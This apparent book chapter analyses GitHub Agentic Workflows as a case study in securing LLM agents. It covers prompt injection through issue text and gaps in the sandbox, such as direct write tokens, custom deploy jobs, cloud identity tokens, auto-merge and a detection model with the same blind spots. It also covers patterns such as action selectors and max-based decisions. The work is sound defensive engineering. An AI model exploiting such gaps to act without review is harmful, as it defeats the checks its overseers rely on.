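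GitHub Agentic Workflows is a product that runs agent loops inside GitHub's pipelines. It is a useful case because its designers assumed that an agent will try to read and change things it shouldn't, and will misuse the channels it is allowed to use, according to *Under the hood*, GitHub's description of the security design.

### Reading first and writing later

A developer defines each of these workflows in a single file. The header specifies what starts the workflow, which permissions it has and which kinds of write operation it may request. The body gives the model its instructions in plain language. A compiler turns the file into an ordinary GitHub pipeline.

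Suppose a project uses the product to label new issues, and a stranger opens an issue with instructions for the model hidden in it. Before the loop starts, fixed code removes control characters from the text, replaces links to unapproved sites and cuts off anything beyond half a megabyte. The code can't recognise every sentence that might persuade the model, so the hidden instructions may still reach it.

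The loop runs in a container, an isolated environment on the machine, with a token that can only read the repository. A firewall limits which sites the loop can contact, and a separate proxy holds the key for the model service so the loop never has it. When the model's output requests a write, such as adding the label "bug", a small server checks the format of the request and stores it in a file, without changing anything on GitHub yet.

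The checks on these stored requests run after the loop ends. Ordinary code drops any kind of write that the developer didn't permit, enforces limits such as three pull requests per run, and strips out secrets and unwanted links. A detection job also has a second model check the requests and any proposed code for prompt injection, leaked secrets and malicious code. According to GitHub's *Security Architecture*, this job has no write permission and returns only a pass or a fail. If the requests pass, another job, which can change issues but not code, adds the label.

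The stranger may still get the wrong label onto the issue. But the loop can't reach a publishing credential, unlike Cline's issue sorter, and it can't change anything while it runs.

GitHub opened a public preview of GitHub Agentic Workflows in June (GitHub, 2026) and made it generally available on 28 October 2026 (Rojas, 2026). The October release added more ways to run loops on a company's own machines, stronger isolation in small virtual machines (which GitHub's home page still describes as a preview), and routing that picks a model to suit the task. Rojas also mentions a default spending cap of $10 per run and an option to require a reviewer before any job that writes.

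GitHub's *Threat Detection* already described the order of reading, checking and writing during the preview, before the release. GitHub has disclosed no adoption figures since October, and it has documented how the design should work but not how often it fails.

### What falls outside the protections

InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) warns that the protections don't cover direct write permissions or custom jobs. One workflow built with the product can therefore count as a passive tool and another as an autonomous agent.

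A developer who grants direct write permission gives the loop's own job a token that can change the repository. A tool call can then change it mid-run, before any filter or detection job has started. GitHub's *Security Best Practices* recommends strict mode for production workflows. Strict mode blocks such permissions, so a team can check for this problem by confirming that every workflow compiles in that mode.

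A custom job is the developer's own code, which runs after the loop and can use secrets. In an example from GitHub's *Custom Safe Outputs*, the loop writes a message and the job posts it to the chat service Slack, using a key that the loop never receives. That job is fairly harmless, but a developer could also write one called "deploy" that takes a version number from the loop and releases that version with the production key. The pipeline would then behave much like version D, even though the loop would hold no credential.

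Access to cloud services can also bypass the separation. One permission lets a workflow request a short-lived identity token, which it can use to log in to Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. GitHub doesn't require this access to go through the storing and checking stages, because the permission can't change the repository. But GitHub's example is a deployment to AWS, and the compiler only prints a reminder to check the cloud provider's settings. A workflow that is read-only on GitHub could therefore have permission to replace a production server.

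Some writes inside the protections can also take effect without anyone seeing them. The permitted writes in GitHub's *Safe Outputs* include an experimental one that merges a pull request once it meets the project's rules, and another that approves a workflow run waiting for approval, although GitHub's product documentation tells teams that they control approvals and merges. If a developer enables merging and the rules don't require a person, the loop's request can change the main code without anyone reading it.

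The detection job doesn't fill that gap, because an automated check isn't human review. By default it uses the same AI engine as the loop, so both may miss the same things, and a developer can switch it off with one line. On the view that unreviewed effects make a workflow an agent, a workflow that merges automatically is an agent even if every request passes every check, while one that can only open pull requests for people to merge is a tool with respect to the main code.

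### A short list of outputs and a separate key

A team that calls a component a tool should be able to list every output the next step will accept from it. Someone can check the list by reading the code that receives the output and confirming that it rejects invalid replies, such as "3, but urgent" for version B. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026; MCP is a standard way of connecting models to tools) likewise requires the pipeline to reject an invalid request instead of carrying it out in some looser form.

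A short list of permitted writes can still allow a great deal. "Create an issue" is one entry on GitHub's list, but the text of an issue can run to 65,000 characters, and no test can cover every text of that length. Limiting the output to one of three labels is much more restrictive. If the developer leaves out the section on permitted writes, GitHub allows the loop to create one issue per run by default.

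GitHub's specification also describes a risk that remains when every check works. The loop may produce content that looks legitimate and stays within the limits but is wrong for the situation. B, for example, could give a score of 2 to a change that deserves an 8.

The credential should belong to a different step from the model. GitHub's specification states this as a condition on every workflow:

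permissions(loop's job) ∩ {all write permissions} = ∅

The job that runs the loop has no write permissions, which a script can check in the compiled files. The specification also bars the loop from reaching the writing job's credentials while it runs, and requires requests to be passed only as stored files, not through shared folders or settings that both jobs can read.

These checks would miss a job that uses its key on whatever the loop requests. Such a job is a confused deputy, like Tymshare's compiler, so moving the key into it achieves little. The team should also ask which requests the writing job would reject. For example, GitHub's jobs that write code restrict changes to certain protected files by default, according to GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)*. B's release job accepts every request with a score of 3 or below.

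### Keeping untrusted text away from the choice

An outsider may be able to misuse a permitted output even if a separate job carries it out. To prevent this, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) propose in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that once a model has read untrusted input, that input must have no way to trigger an action that could harm the system or its surroundings. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current models can reliably guarantee this, so they describe six designs that limit what agents can do in order to make them more resistant to attack.

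The simplest pattern is the action selector. A developer writes a fixed list of actions, and the model only translates a request into one or more of them. A shop's chatbot might fetch a link to the customer's last order, or direct the customer to the settings for passwords or payment details. The results of these actions never go back to the model, so a malicious instruction in an order record can't change what the chatbot does next.

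The pattern makes an assistant less useful. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider an assistant that a user asks to find all tax-related PDF files and move them to one folder. The model can't open a file to see whether it concerns tax, so developers would have to write suitable search commands in advance. The assistant would then lose most of the flexible searching that made a model attractive. The problem is milder for the customer service chatbot, which would refuse a reasonable request that its developers hadn't thought of. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply the pattern to only these two of their ten case studies.

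Version B lacks the property that makes an action selector safe, although it resembles one with two actions. The assistant's model reads its user's request but not the files. B's model reads the change itself, which an attacker may have written.

B is closer to another of their designs, in which a separate model call reads each untrusted file and can return only something like a yes or a no. A malicious file can then get itself misclassified, but it can't affect how the system treats the others. This limit works well if the question is whether a file contains an invoice, but in B an attacker only needs to get one change misclassified.

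The team can check a pipeline for this weakness by tracing, for each consequential action, which text could determine whether it happens and what it affects. GitHub has a useful default setting in which fixed code applies a write to the issue or pull request that started the run, and the loop can choose a different target only if the developer permits it. Under that default, a stranger's issue might be given the wrong label because of its own text, but that text couldn't cause somebody else's issue to be closed.

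Attack tests are a weaker check because they cover only the attacks the testers thought of. Tracing can also fail if it misses an indirect route, such as stored data that a later run reads. GitHub's specification sorts runs into four levels of trust and stores data separately for each level, to prevent a run that handles a stranger's text from passing data to a more trusted run.

### A model that can only make decisions stricter

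A team can use a model's judgement and still avoid most of this danger if the model can change a decision in only one direction. Suppose the pipeline numbers its possible outcomes by strictness, with 1 for release, 2 for waiting for a person and 3 for rejection. A fixed rule gives each change one number, the model gives it another, and the pipeline uses the larger:

outcome = max(rule, model)

An attacker who gets the model to return 1 ends up with the same result the rule would have given without the model. GitHub's detection job is limited in a similar way. It can block a write that the loop requested but can't add one, and if detection fails, the workflow stops.

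B's team could use version A's rule, which gives documentation changes a 1 and everything else a 2. If 60 of the 200 weekly changes touch only documentation, at most 60 could go live automatically, down from 140 in B as designed. People would have to review at least 80 more changes a week, which would take about 2.7 hours at two minutes each. A looser rule would save some of that time, for instance by also allowing small changes outside the payment code if the tests pass. But the rule has to be good enough to trust by itself, because an attacker can cancel out the model's contribution.

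The team can test the design by replacing the model with a line of code that always returns 1. If the pipeline then releases a change that the rule alone would have held, the model has more authority than the team intended.

The design can fail when a stricter decision isn't safer. Holding back a fix for a security hole leaves the hole open, and an outsider who can influence the model might deliberately get the fix held. For urgent fixes, the team needs someone who can override the model and release the change quickly.

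### Limits, rollback and feedback

Limits on the number of actions help when the other conditions fail. GitHub's defaults allow one new issue, one comment and one merge per run, if the developer has enabled those writes. A team can test a limit by running the pipeline in a copy of the repository and requesting more actions than the limit allows.

A limit per run doesn't restrict the number of runs. A stranger who opens 100 issues may start 100 runs. GitHub also sets a daily budget for each workflow, which is 5,000 credits, or $50, by default. In the sample figures on GitHub's home page, five ordinary runs averaged about 31 credits each, and a sixth stopped at its cap after 44 turns. At 31 credits a run, the daily budget would allow about 160 runs, and up to 160 merges. A spending cap is therefore a poor substitute for a limit on releases per day, and neither limits the harm a single release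 can do.

To check that a release can be reversed, the team should release a faulty version in a realistic copy of the shop, restore the old version and measure how long that takes. A rehearsal with an empty database may go well even though the real release would change the format of every customer record. Some effects, such as sent emails, can't be undone even by restoring the old version.

GitHub lets a loop make one stored request depend on another, so that a comment announcing an update appears only if the update has succeeded. But if a later write fails, GitHub doesn't undo the earlier ones. Developers can use staged mode to preview every write without carrying it out.

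Limits can also fail when one run starts another. Starting other workflows is one of the writes a developer can permit. GitHub's main reference gives the default limit as three starts per run, but its FAQ gives one. If each run can start three more, a single run could lead to 3, then 9, then 27, for a total of 40 including the first, without any run exceeding its limit.

To look for unplanned feedback, the team can draw a diagram of everything the component can change and everything those changes can trigger, including shared files and schedules. Any path that leads back to the component without passing a person needs a limit or a break. The diagram goes out of date when somebody adds a workflow or permits a write that removes a person from the path. For example, permission to approve waiting GitHub workflow runs lets the component bypass the human approval that often stops one workflow's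 pull request from triggering the next workflow.

### Logs and later changes

The team needs a log to find out whether the other conditions hold, though a log can't stop an action. GitHub records network traffic at the firewall, model requests at the proxy and tool calls at the servers that run them. It also records when the loop reads certain sensitive settings.

A team can test its records by trying to reconstruct one of last month's releases from them alone. The records should show the text the model received, the versions of the prompt and the model, the output, the result of each check and the credential used to make the change. They should also include requests the pipeline refused, because these may be the only sign of an attack that almost worked. Logs fail if the component can alter them or if nobody reads them, as with the 97 emails at Knight Capital.

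A classification describes the component as it was when it was checked. In GitHub's product, a change to the permissions, tools or triggers takes effect only after somebody recompiles the workflow, which is a natural time to repeat the assessment. A change to the instructions takes effect on the next run without recompiling, so somebody could rewrite the prompt and the earlier compile-time checks would still appear valid.

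A fingerprint can catch some of these changes. GitHub's compiler calculates one for the header of the file, so the pipeline can detect if someone changes a limit from 1 to -1, which means no limit. A team could do the same for the prompt, the model version and the list of tools, and stop the pipeline if the fingerprint no longer matches the version the team assessed. The team could then run the new version on a saved set of changes with known answers.

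This fails if a supplier changes a model but keeps its name. Automatic model routing causes a similar problem, because two runs may use different models even though nobody has edited anything. Permissions on other systems can also change unnoticed, because an administrator can widen what the production key allows without changing the pipeline's own files.

### Version B, condition by condition

The table applies the conditions to version B as the team first designed it.

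| Condition | Does B meet it? | What the team could add |
|---|---|---|
| Short list of outputs | Yes, if code rejects everything except whole numbers from 1 to 10 | Tests with invalid replies |
| Authority in a separate step | Only formally; the release job acts on every low score | Rules that the release job applies itself |
| Untrusted text can't choose the action | No; the text of a change affects its score | A model that can only make the decision stricter |
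| Limits on number and rate | No | A daily maximum slightly above the usual 28 releases |
| Reversibility | Partly; the team can restore the old version | Staged rollouts and rehearsals |
| No unplanned feedback | Yes, until another workflow submits changes | A person who approves machine-written changes |
| Logs | Unknown | A record of each change, prompt version and score |
| Reassessment | Unknown | A fingerprint of the prompt and the model |

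Rollback can make B look quite safe. With illustrative figures, suppose B releases 140 changes a week automatically, 1% of them are harmful, and the team rolls back 90% of the harmful ones before they do lasting damage. The number that remains is

140 × 0.01 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.14 a week

or about seven a year. A team that can repair seven bad releases a year might reasonably accept this.

However, the team would need good evidence for the 90%. At 1.4 harmful releases a week, it would see its first ten in about seven weeks. If it rolled back nine of them in time, the true rate could still be as low as about 55%, at the 95% confidence level, which would leave more than 30 harmful releases a year. A quiet period also proves little, because if seven harmful releases a year remained and came at random, just over half of all months would have none.

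The estimate fails more seriously if an outsider can write text that lowers the score. The 1% describes ordinary mistakes by people trying to improve the shop, so it doesn't apply to an attacker's changes. Suppose, again as an illustration, that an outsider submits five harmful changes in a week, each with a comment written to get a low score, and four go live. The outsider also chooses faults that the shop's monitoring doesn't measure, so the team rolls back only one in time. That leaves three harmful releases after one week, about 21 times the estimate.

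The attacker then partly controls both the share of harmful changes and the chance of rollback, so measurements from quieter months don't predict them. A release that copies the customer database can finish in minutes, and restoring the old version won't undo the copying. Limiting each author to one automatic release would slow the attack but not stop it, since the attacker could open more accounts.

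B can therefore be called a tool for everything except its main decision, whether to release a submitted change. If the team adopts the one-directional design, B can be called a tool for releases too, because no score can then lead to the release of a change that the fixed rule would have held.

### Classifying a component

A team can turn these conditions into a short procedure:

1. Draw a boundary around everything that runs between one human check and the next, including shared files and any workflows the component can start.
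2. Assume that the model returns the worst output the code will accept, and list the changes that could follow. Base the list on credentials and later steps, not on the instructions in the prompt.
3. For each change on the list, find out who or what has to allow it. Count a person only if the team has some evidence that this person catches harmful cases. Count a fixed rule only if it examines the particular case without relying on the model's output. Don't count a second model.
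4. Call the component a tool for changes that need permission from such a person or rule, and an agent for the rest.
5. Record the prompt, model, tools and permissions next to the result, and repeat the procedure when any of them changes.

Limits and rollback don't affect the label. They help the team decide whether it can accept an agent in that position.

Version C's boundary runs from the submitted change to the approver's decision. Its worst output is a misleading proposal or a long series of tests that costs money. A person must approve each release, so C is a tool for releases, provided that this person does better than the testers who blocked about one dangerous command in seven. Nobody approves the tests, so C is an agent when it spends money on them, though a spending cap per run may make that acceptable.

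The team also has to confirm that the release job deploys exactly the version the person approved. One of GitHub's permitted writes lets a loop add code to an existing pull request. If C's loop could do that after the approval, the shop could get code the person never reviewed.

Version D has no human check before release, so the boundary includes the production server. Its worst output could be any command that the tools accept and the deployment credential permits. No person or rule examines such a command before it runs, so D is an agent for every change the credential permits.

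D's team could narrow that range of changes without adding a reviewer by moving the credential to a release job that deploys only the change that started the run, accepts one request per run and refuses anything that touches the payment code. The team would also have to block the shell tool's access to the production server. D would then be a tool for server settings and payment code, but still an agent for the releases that the job accepts, with about as much authority as B.
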